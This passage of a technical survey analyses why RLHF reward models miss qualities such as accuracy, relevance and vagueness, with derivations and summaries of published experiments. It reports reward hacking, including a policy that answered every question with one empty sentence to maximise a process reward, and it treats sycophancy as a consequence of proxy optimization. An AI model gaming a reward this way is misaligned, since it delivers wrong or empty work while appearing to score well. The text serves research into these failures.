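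Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always chooses the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. Some theoretical work avoids this difficulty by assumption. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), for instance, requires the smallest eigenvalue to stay above a positive constant.

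How developers generate the answers affects which directions their data cover. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a data set can measure from those its annotators express. A data set can measure a preference only if it has pairs whose answers differ in the relevant way. The team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a small network to describe the difference with 32 features, about four of them active per pair.

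Two of the data sets gave annotators the same instructions but covered different directions. PRISM drew answers independently from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers that reflected diverse values, which produced more variation in topic and less in style. The method is a poor test of whether the data cover accuracy. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because its numerical representations probably don't capture correctness.

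Absolute judgments can supply some of the missing information because they also use differences between pairs, not just within them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses them for a related problem. It models each response's utility with a mean and a standard deviation, and proves that comparisons alone can't identify both. The probabilities that the utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds give two equations for these two unknowns. But this works only for the kinds of prompts and responses in the data.

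### How weight decay makes an uncovered direction blind

In the example, accuracy is uncovered but not yet blind, because the estimated weight is noisy but centered on 3. What makes it blind is a common safeguard against noise. Weight decay, or a ridge penalty, adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. Near its minimum, the loss for one weight is roughly a parabola with curvature $I_j$, so training minimizes

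$$\tfrac{1}{2} I_j (w_j - \hat w_j)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_j^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_j = \frac{I_j}{I_j + \lambda}\,\hat w_j$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the estimate without a penalty. The information is 2,500 for clarity and 1 for accuracy. Suppose the unpenalized estimates happen to equal the true weights, and set $\lambda$ to 99, which is about 0.01 per comparison. The penalty then shrinks the clarity weight from 1 to 0.96 and the accuracy weight from 3 to 0.03. The calculation again assumes near-even comparisons and independent features, but the contrast is too large to depend on the details.

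The penalty also makes the problem harder to detect. It reduces the standard error of the accuracy weight from 1 to 0.01, so reward models trained on fresh samples of 10,000 comparisons would all have nearly the same tiny weight. Held-out comparisons wouldn't help much either, because the penalized model ranks 98% of pairs in the same order as the true reward when the pairs are like those in the training data and their differences are normally distributed.

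Early stopping has a similar effect. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, the same approximation gives $w_j(t) = \hat w_j(1 - e^{-I_j t})$ after training time $t$. When the clarity weight has reached 99% of its final value, the accuracy weight has reached about 0.2% of its own. If a feature never differs within pairs, the gradient for its weight is zero, so the weight stays at its starting value.

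The shrinkage also depends on the scale of each feature in the hidden state. If the network represented accuracy on a scale 50 times larger, the within-pair variance would be 1 and the true weight 0.06. The same penalty would then shrink the weight by only 4%. Weight decay therefore suppresses features that the network encodes at a small scale, as well as features that the pairs cover poorly. Rescaling would prevent this shrinkage, but the estimate would be as noisy as before.

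More data of the same kind would help slowly, since keeping half of the accuracy weight would take 990,000 comparisons. If the pairs differed ten times as much in accuracy, the original 10,000 comparisons would be enough to keep about half.

### Correlated features and easy cues

Even large differences in accuracy don't determine its weight if accuracy always varies together with another feature. Suppose that in every pair one answer leads by the same amount in clarity and accuracy. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 4. Among weights with this sum, a light ridge penalty picks those with the smallest sum of squares, 2 and 2. The reward model still rewards accuracy, but too little, and it rewards clarity too much.

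The penalty splits the weight much less evenly when one feature varies more than the other. If the lead in accuracy is always a tenth of the lead in clarity, the comparisons determine only that $w_c + 0.1\,w_a = 1.3$, where $w_c$ and $w_a$ are the weights on clarity and accuracy. The penalty then selects about 1.29 for clarity and 0.13 for accuracy. Clarity gets almost all the weight because it varies more, even though accuracy matters three times as much. The fit is nearly perfect as long as the two features keep varying together.

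*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) encountered this difficulty when estimating the effects of 24 features on 15,000 human comparisons. Two of the features measured explicit and implicit agreement with the user. Their estimated effects were negatively correlated, so raising one estimate while lowering the other explained the labels about equally well. The paper warns that the separate estimates may be unreliable.

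The Bradley-Terry loss reinforces easy cues because pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin barely affect training. A pair that the easy cue ranks correctly by a margin of 3 affects the reward model about a tenth as strongly as a tied pair, so training on it does little to teach the model a second reason for the same label.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, provided early experimental evidence from simulated robots. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, trained a neural reward model on them, and optimized one policy against the model and another against the true reward.

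| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the policies trained on them higher scores than the successful policies, so weak optimization did not cause the failures. In nearly all the examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance becomes negative behind the head, so moving the spoon past the person raised the score. This error is mostly spurious sensitivity in a direction the data did not cover.

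In another test, Tien and colleagues produced a true blind direction by removing information about the food from the reward model's input. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information missing still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward model.

The beginning of a text answer may be an easy cue to whether it is preferred. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each training pair to the same fraction of their length, then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. With a Skywork data set, accuracy was 75.9% after training on full answers, 76.4% with the first 40% of each answer, and 69.9% with the first 25%. A data set of human-written answers showed a similar pattern, with accuracies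 of 70.1%, 69.9% and 67.1% for the same three lengths. The labels are therefore largely predictable from how answers begin, so training puts limited pressure on a reward model to learn from the rest.

Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the totals, though. With the Skywork data, cutting answers to 40% lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% but raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. The experiment also doesn't show that a model trained on full answers ignores their endings, and the Skywork classifier that Huang and colleagues tested did better on errors near the end.

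### Which features a network learns

The linear calculations take the features as given, but a neural network has to learn them, and it can fail even when its input contains all the necessary information. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model of Tien and colleagues received the robot's positions and forces but didn't learn to recognize a successful scratch. More data and a larger network didn't solve this. Performance improved sharply when the team added a feature that directly indicated a scratch.

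Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze feature learning in a setting simple enough for proofs. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent normal variables, and the true reward depends on a single combination of them:

$$r^*(x) = g(\theta^{*\top}x)$$

The network is trained on noisy values of this reward and has to learn both the direction $\theta^*$ and the curve $g$. If the reward mostly rises along $\theta^*$, the correlation between inputs and rewards reveals the direction. If the reward peaks in the middle, as when answers can be too short or too long, this correlation can vanish, and the network has to learn the direction from a subtler statistical pattern.

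The analysis weights each training example by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $y$ is its observed reward. This weighting can reveal a signal that plain correlation would miss. As long as the temperature $\beta_1$ stays above a threshold that doesn't grow with $d$, a constant fraction of the network's neurons learn $\theta^*$. A temperature that is too low early in training may concentrate learning on a few misleading high-reward examples.

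Once the network has found the direction, Higuchi and colleagues fit the output weights and ask how much true reward the resulting policy loses. For a deployment temperature $\beta$, which plays the role of the KL coefficient, the loss due to errors in the learned reward $\hat r$ is at most

$$\frac{2M}{\beta}\; D\; \min_c \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(\hat r(x) - r^*(x) - c)^2\big]}$$

Here $M$ is the largest magnitude of the true reward in the region studied, and the constant $c$ removes the harmless uniform shift in score. The average is over $\nu$, a distribution that gives more weight to high-reward examples, and $D$ is larger when $\nu$ poorly covers the responses between the ideal policy and the learned one. The loss therefore depends on the error on responses that optimization makes common, so a small average error under the reference policy doesn't guarantee a small loss.

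The penalized model with weights 0.96 and 0.03 gives score gaps that are typically off by about 0.07 on pairs like its training data. But if optimization made answers one unit less accurate, the model's estimate of the change in true reward would be off by about 3. For the same reason, an audit on old responses can miss errors that appear after developers correct a reward model and optimize against it again.

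In practice the weights have to come from a learned proxy, which adds a factor to the bound that grows when the proxy gives its highest scores to a narrow set of inputs. This result supports measuring error under the optimized policy, but the analysis is less informative about which features a reward model will neglect. Its inputs vary equally in every direction, its labels are numerical rewards, and only one direction affects the reward, so it can't show a reward model learning clarity in place of accuracy.

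### What annotators overlook

Better coverage and better fitting both rely on labels that reflect the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose labelers notice a difference in accuracy in only one pair in ten, and otherwise judge by clarity. For small differences, the best-fitting weight on accuracy is then about 0.3 instead of 3. If they never notice, the weight is zero. A reward model with this weight has learned the labels correctly, and pairs with larger differences in accuracy help only if labelers notice those differences more often.

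Standard corrections for unreliable annotators don't address this. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability score and multiply all reward gaps by it. A single score can describe an annotator who is careless in general, but not one who judges clarity well and misses factual errors. Some versions let reliability vary with the type of prompt, which would help only if what annotators overlook also depends on the type of prompt.

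What annotators notice also seems to depend on how they are asked to judge. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) asked some people to rate answers separately and others to rank them side by side, and found that the two methods disagreed on some pairs. People who ranked pointed to differences between the answers, such as one sounding "a bit unnatural", while people who rated mostly explained why each answer was good. The paper attributes the disagreement to the form of feedback, although different people did the rating and the ranking.

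Labels can also cancel out when annotators have opposing preferences. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in the HH-RLHF data set tended to vote against answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. In LMArena, where users vote on anonymous models, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two data sets could learn a weight near zero on refusing harmful requests, even though the data cover that direction well and both groups care about it. More comparisons from the same mixture would only make that near-zero estimate more precise.

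## What reward models have been measured to miss

Preference data can leave a reward model blind to almost any quality of an answer, so only experiments can show what actual reward models miss. Researchers have most often tested whether scores depend on the question, because they can replace the question and keep the answer the same. They have also inserted errors into solutions, made specific answers vague, and checked whether reward models prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones.

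### Deleting or replacing the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested how scores change when the question is deleted or replaced, and found that deleting it changes them relatively little. The reward models in the study estimate the probability that a mathematical solution is correct, and were trained on labels of right and wrong rather than on preferences. The team sampled 32 solutions per question, altered the input, and measured how far the score moved in either direction. With a Skywork process model, pairing a solution with a different question moved scores more than deleting the question did. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had the largest effect, especially for grade-school word problems.

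The team then tested whether these changes affect which solution a reward model picks. A language model wrote $N$ solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one after seeing an altered input. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen solutions, Skywork process model, N = 16 | Llama solutions, outcome model, N = 8 | Llama solutions, process model, N = 8 |
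|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps deleted | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps deleted | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question replaced | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

With the full input, the Llama outcome model raises the share of solved problems by 10.4 points. Deleting the question reduces that gain by 3.0 points, and replacing it eliminates the gain. A scorer that ignored the question would pick the same solution whichever question it received, so these models do use the question. They probably keep most of the gain without it because a worked solution repeats much of the problem. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because selection adds only 2.1 points even with the full input.

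All the candidates in this test are attempts at the same problem. They differ in correctness but barely in relevance, so the results can't show whether a reward model would penalize a good solution to a different problem.

### Neglect of the conversation

Reward models for chat have to judge an answer against the whole conversation. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained one from LLaMA 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. They then hid increasing amounts of the conversation, starting with the oldest text. Accuracy on new pairs was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half hidden, 68.5% with 90% hidden and 61.8% with 97% hidden. With 90% hidden, the reward model kept 84% of its advantage over random guessing.

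This result suggests blindness to context, but the data could also explain it. The passages that GPT-4o marked as important for judging the answers tended to come late in the conversation, so they were the last to be removed. Both answers in a pair also reply to the same conversation, so one is probably seldom much more relevant than the other. If so, relevance is a direction that neither the training pairs nor the test pairs cover, and a model could reach high accuracy without using the context.

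Dou and colleagues also rewrote conversations so that a good answer no longer answered the user's request. In one, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and the assistant recommends meal prepping and a variety of whole foods. In the rewritten version, the user asks for other ways to reduce their environmental impact. The score for the same answer fell only from 3.06 to 2.91.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because these scores are only meaningful relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 2.91 in the new conversation could still score lower than every suitable answer. Models trained on right and wrong labels don't have this problem, because their scores are probabilities.

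A better test compares two answers within each context. The team used the RPR data set, which pairs each question and its two answers with two scenarios, one where answer A is better and one where answer B is. The reward model failed to switch its preference in 81% of cases. This is good evidence that context had too little influence, though not that it had none. If A led by 2 points in the first scenario and by 0.1 in the second, the scenario would have moved the margin by 1.9 points, but the case would still count as a failure. The model had also not been trained on scenarios of this kind.

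Some of the neglect seems correctable. Dou and colleagues trained another reward model with a bonus for attending to relevant parts of the context, and it scored the misplaced diet answer 1.57 instead of 2.89. They trained policies against both reward models and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses on 100 prompts per task. For summaries of Reddit posts, where the context is the post itself, the policy trained against the new reward model won 62% of comparisons and lost 29%. The reward model's accuracy on outside preference data improved much less, from 58.8% to 60.7%. All of these experiments used the same base model.

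### Eight edits to mathematical solutions

*Reward Under Attack* provides the most detailed measurements of individual features. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues started from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit and checked that each had worked, and the team inspected cases in which the score moved by more than 0.5. Four of the edits leave the reasoning intact. Of the other four, one replaces the question, one changes its numbers, one deletes it, and one inserts an unfounded assumption into the solution.

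The team scored the results with two process reward models of 7 billion parameters. Skywork's estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the team used its score for the last step. Qwen's looks for wrong steps, and the team used the lowest score of any step. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The paper's appendix gives these mean changes:

| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
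| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "Add the numbers" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | A one-line division gets an explanation | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | A formula loses its introduction | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering | The result of a step comes before the reason | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question replaced | A solution about walking to work follows a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed | The question now says 8 miles, but the solution uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
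| Assumption inserted | The solution assumes that two numbers exceed 20 | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | Only the solution remains | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four rows show desirable invariance. The replaced question is the most worrying of the other rows. Both models penalized a solution to an unrelated problem less than half as much as a solution to the right problem with the wrong numbers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* found the same order when it measured absolute changes. This may be because mismatched numbers contradict the question at particular steps, while a solution to another problem can be correct at every step.

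The inserted assumption is less clearly a case of blindness. If later steps never use it, the final answer may still be correct, so a high score is partly justified for a model that estimates the chance of success. Qwen's model is designed to identify wrong steps, so its score should respond more strongly, and it did.

The paper's main text does not match this table on replaced questions. The main text reports a typical fall of 0.8 for Skywork and little change for Qwen, but in the table Qwen has the larger average fall. Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The paper is also inconsistent about inserted assumptions. A caption in the appendix says that Qwen misses them, but the table shows an average fall of 0.78, and the main text describes severe penalties in some cases and none in others.

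It is therefore unclear which model is worse at detecting irrelevant solutions, but these solutions often kept much of their score. Changing the numbers lowered Qwen's scores by 0.85 on average, so if the edits began from similar solutions, the original scores averaged at least 0.85. Solutions to the wrong problem would then still average more than 0.5 after a fall of 0.32.

Other studies also found that process models give some wrong steps high scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports this both in models that classify steps and in models that write out a judgment. It attributes the problem partly to training data, where most labels are positive because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026) found that process models did far worse on logical and scientific reasoning than on mathematics, with scores generally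 under 30%, and tended to accept faulty reasoning.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that existing process reward models failed to detect data analysis code that runs normally but computes the wrong result. They also gave low scores to steps in which a wrongly guessed column name produced an error message, even when the analysis recovered and reached the correct answer. The scores may have depended more on visible signs of failure than on whether the analysis was right.

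### Training policies on these scores

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with only process scores as its reward. It trained on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students. They used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model as before, but a smaller Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters.

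Training against Skywork raised the policy's average reward from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Training against Qwen raised the reward to 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0% because the policy answered every question with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Qwen result is a good example of a blind direction. The true reward depends on whether the response makes progress toward an answer, but the proxy depended only on whether it contained a wrong step. The rule for combining step scores made this worse. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, then

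$$R = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n) \le r_1$$

so a response can never gain by continuing past its first step. Once an empty opening sentence has a score of 1, every further step can only keep the reward the same or lower it. With a different rule, such as adding up the step scores, the policy would have had no reason to stop there, though it might have learned to write many empty steps.

With Skywork, responses became more elaborate without becoming correct. To find out how much of the higher reward came from wording, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam, keeping the mathematics the same. The original policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

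$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

This 43% is evidence of spurious sensitivity, because the score changed when only the wording did. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. This 57% is more likely than the 43% to reflect blindness to errors in the mathematics.

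Rephrasing lowered scores by 0.169 here, but by only 0.02 on average in the earlier edit tests. The two figures come from Skywork models of different sizes, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference is consistent with training having pushed the policy toward wording that the reward model happened to favor. An invariance measured on ordinary solutions may not hold for solutions from a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score.

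The rising reward is more informative than the flat accuracy. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, and a policy that almost never finds a correct answer can learn little even from a perfect checker. The paper reports no comparison run that rewarded correct final answers, so the reward models may not be the only reason accuracy didn't improve. But they did give high rewards to wrong and empty responses.

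Separate experiments searched directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings worked far better against the small Skywork model than against the two larger models.

### Style, jargon and vagueness

A better-documented problem with reward models for general chat is that their scores depend on style, which can hide whether they also depend on substance. *RM-Bench* (2024) separates the two by using a better and a worse answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing answers in the same style tests whether the scores reflect the difference in substance. Accuracy near 50% on those pairs would indicate that the reward model can't tell which answer is better, however strongly it favors formatting. The drop in accuracy when the worse answer has the more attractive style measures how much style biases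 the scores.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, increasing one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the results to remove that feature, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people compared the versions in 100 pairs per feature. The researchers ran the same pairs through four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data and three general language models acting as judges.

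Overall, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's. Most of this is spurious sensitivity, because a scorer insensitive to these features would not consistently favor padding.

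The results for jargon and vagueness are closer to blindness. People preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, but reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Reward models chose vague answers in about 61% of cases. For both features, they disagreed with people slightly more than half the time. If a reward model's score hardly depended on jargon, small irrelevant differences would decide each pair, so the model would choose the jargon version about half the time and disagree with people about as often. But Bharadwaj and colleagues recorded only which version won, not by how much. Large errors in both directions would produce the same percentages, so the results are consistent with blindness but don't prove it.

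The vagueness pairs also cover a narrow subject, research on language processing, and three of the paper's authors judged them because the subject required expertise. One question was about how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The more specific answer discusses particular kinds of models and what they can do, while the vague one lists headings such as data, methods and applications. Most of the human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

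Bharadwaj and colleagues trained these reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by almost 23 points for vagueness and by 17 for jargon. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for list formatting and agreement with the user, but with 100 pairs per feature those increases are within sampling error. The models could therefore learn to detect vagueness from the text, but their original training had not made proper use of that information.

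### Factual errors and off-topic answers

Some results are much more favorable to reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them on sets of one good and three bad answers, where random guessing would score 25%. In the factuality questions, some errors were ordinary language model mistakes, and others came from models instructed to make subtle errors, such as a false claim about scoring in an otherwise sensible comparison of two forms of cricket. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model identified the accurate answer 84.6% of the time, and the best score among the leading models was 87.2%.

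The team found reward models "adept at picking up on induced errors", but questions on which all the bad answers contained natural errors were harder. An audit that plants errors may therefore overestimate how well a reward model will detect the errors a policy makes by itself. The benchmark could add to this overestimate because the team kept only questions on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed about which answer was accurate. The roughly 30% it discarded probably included some of the errors that are hardest to detect.

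Malik and colleagues also tested relevance, using slightly altered versions of a question to generate answers that stay on the subject but miss the point. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the bad answers discuss its environmental effects, its influence on international relations, or public opinion. Of the 21 leading models, 17 chose the relevant answer more than 90% of the time, and the Skywork model did so 98.4% of the time. The Skywork model was built on LLaMA 3.1 8B, like the reward model that gave too little attention to conversations in *Lost in the Context*. The architecture evidently allows a reward model to detect irrelevance, at least when the question is short and comes right before the answer.

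Training data made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two collections of comparisons. One was the mix of 270,000 comparisons used for Tulu, an open family of language models, in which GPT-4o was the judge. The other was Skywork's collection of 80,000. The table gives the percentage of correct choices made by the best reward model for each combination.

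| Base model | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Relevance, Tulu data | Relevance, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | 74.3 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama 8B | 75.4 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 |

For every base model, training on the Tulu data led to better detection of factual errors, while training on the Skywork data led to better detection of irrelevant answers. Llama 8B trained on both collections kept most of each advantage, scoring 74.3% on factuality and 90.7% on relevance. Llama 70B trained on both scored higher on factuality (81.3%) but lower on relevance (86.5%). These results fit the idea that weak sensitivity often comes from what the training comparisons cover, though the two collections also differ in size and in who supplied the labels.

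Whether a reward model is blind to relevance or accuracy depends on the model, its training data and the kind of error. The most convincing failures involve mistakes that leave each sentence looking acceptable, such as a sound solution to another problem, an opening that is never followed up, or code that runs but computes the wrong quantity. Researchers chose nearly all of these features by hand, so automated searches may find others.

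The most widespread weakness in *RewardBench 2* was in judging whether answers followed exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checks whether an answer complies, and all four answers to a question come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. Of the 21 leading reward models, 15 scored the compliant answer highest in at most half of the cases, and the best did so in 66.3%. All of them did better than the 25% expected by chance, so compliance did affect their scores, but for most of them it often counted for less than the ordinary differences between answers from one model.

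## Why an ignored feature drifts with a rewarded one

Optimization can lower accuracy even though it leaves the odds between equally scored responses unchanged, because it changes how common each score is. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are clear, and that 40% of the clear answers and 60% of the unclear ones are accurate, so overall accuracy is 50%. A reward model scores clear answers 1 and unclear answers 0, regardless of accuracy. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a clear answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so 88% of its answers are clear. Of the clear answers, 40% are still accurate, but overall accuracy falls to 42%.

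### The covariance identity

This effect has a simple general formula. Write $\alpha = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization, and let $f$ be any feature of a response. For a given prompt, the average of $f$ under the optimal policy $\pi_\alpha$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[f\,e^{\alpha r}\big]}{Z(\alpha)}, \qquad Z(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\alpha r}\big]$$

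Differentiating $e^{\alpha r}$ with respect to $\alpha$ brings down a factor of $r$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f\,r\,e^{\alpha r}]}{Z(\alpha)} - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f\,e^{\alpha r}]}{Z(\alpha)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r\,e^{\alpha r}]}{Z(\alpha)}$$

Each fraction is an average under $\pi_\alpha$, so the right-hand side is a covariance:

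$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f r] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(f, r)$$

A feature's average therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy. This holds even if $r$ doesn't depend on $f$. If $f$ is the proxy reward itself, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so the average proxy reward never falls as optimization gets stronger. If $f$ is the true reward $r^*$, the rate is $\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(r^*, r)$, which can have either sign.

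Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, proves the same identity for a different kind of reweighting, in which the responses are fixed and the mix of prompts shifts toward those with high scores. Gaikwad concludes that the proxy value rises while the true value stalls or falls whenever the proxy value has a positive covariance with the score and the true value does not. This result doesn't describe RLHF directly, because a policy can't choose its prompts during training.

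The identity gives a rate, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a matching formula for the total change:

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(f,\, e^{\alpha r}\big)}{Z(\alpha)}$$

If $f$ is statistically independent of the score among the reference policy's responses, it is also independent of $e^{\alpha r}$, so the right-hand side is zero at every strength and the feature doesn't shift at the exact optimum. A feature correlated with the score generally does shift, even though it isn't rewarded.

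Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so a feature must also vary to move. In the opening example, the covariance between accuracy and the score shrinks from −0.05 at the start to −0.02 at $\alpha = 2$, because few unclear answers remain to be replaced. The company Reflection faced this problem when it trained its model Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the initial policy rarely abstained, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples, two-thirds of which were abstentions. For reinforcement learning, Reflection then discarded questions on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward.

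Only the covariance between the two features among responses to the same prompt affects the drift. Clarity and accuracy may be positively correlated across a whole data set because hard questions get answers that are both less clear and less accurate than answers to easy questions. But the policy can't change which questions it receives. If the clearer answers to each question are less accurate, rewarding clarity will lower accuracy despite the positive correlation in the pooled data.

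### A Gaussian example

The running example, with a proxy reward of $c$ and a true reward of $c + 3a$, can be solved exactly if clarity and accuracy are normally distributed. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, with correlation $\rho$. With $z = (c,a)$, $w = (1,0)$ and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the two features, the optimal policy has a density proportional to

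$$e^{-\frac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \,+\, \alpha w^\top z}$$

Completing the square turns the exponent into

$$-\tfrac12\,(z-\alpha\Sigma w)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\alpha\Sigma w) + \text{constant}$$

This is another normal distribution with the same covariance matrix and a new mean, $\alpha\Sigma w = (\alpha, \alpha\rho)$. Clarity therefore rises by $\alpha$ and accuracy changes by $\alpha\rho$. The true reward changes by $\alpha(1+3\rho)$, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is $\tfrac12\alpha^2 w^\top\Sigma w = \alpha^2/2$.

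With $\rho = -0.5$ and $1/\beta = 2$, clarity rises by 2 and accuracy falls by 1, so the true reward changes by $2 - 3 = -1$. The KL divergence is 2 nats. The table compares this case with two other correlations. Its last column gives the largest gain in true reward that any policy could achieve with a KL divergence of 2 nats, which is $\sqrt{2\times 2}$ times the standard deviation of the true reward.

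| Correlation | Clarity | Accuracy | True reward | KL cost (nats) | Best possible gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | +5.3 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | +6.3 |
| +0.5 | +2 | +1 | +5 | 2 | +7.2 |

The proxy reward and the KL divergence are the same in every row, so a developer who monitors only these two numbers couldn't distinguish a run that helps readers from one that harms them. The KL divergence doesn't depend on the correlation because it comes only from the change in clarity; optimization leaves the distribution of accuracy among equally clear answers unchanged. With a correlation of −0.5, the reference policy's answers with a clarity of 2 already had an average accuracy of −1, and optimization makes such answers typical.

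In every row, blindness to accuracy keeps the gain below the best possible one, but the true reward falls only if the correlation is below −1/3. Best-of-N behaves in much the same way. Keeping the clearest of 27 answers raises clarity by about 2 and changes accuracy by $\rho$ times that amount, at a distance of 2.3 nats from the reference policy.

### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

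A Gaussian model can't reproduce the curves Gao and colleagues measured, in which the gold score rose and then fell. The covariance matrix is the same at every $\alpha$, so the true reward changes linearly with $\alpha$. The true reward is also linear in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, because $\alpha = \sqrt2\,d$.

For the true reward to rise and then fall, its covariance with the proxy has to start positive and become negative. Differentiating the identity once more shows how fast a covariance changes:

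$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(f,r) = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[(f-\bar f)(r-\bar r)^2\big]$$

where bars mark averages under the current policy. For Gaussian features this is zero by symmetry. It is negative if $f$ tends to be low when the score is far from its average in either direction.

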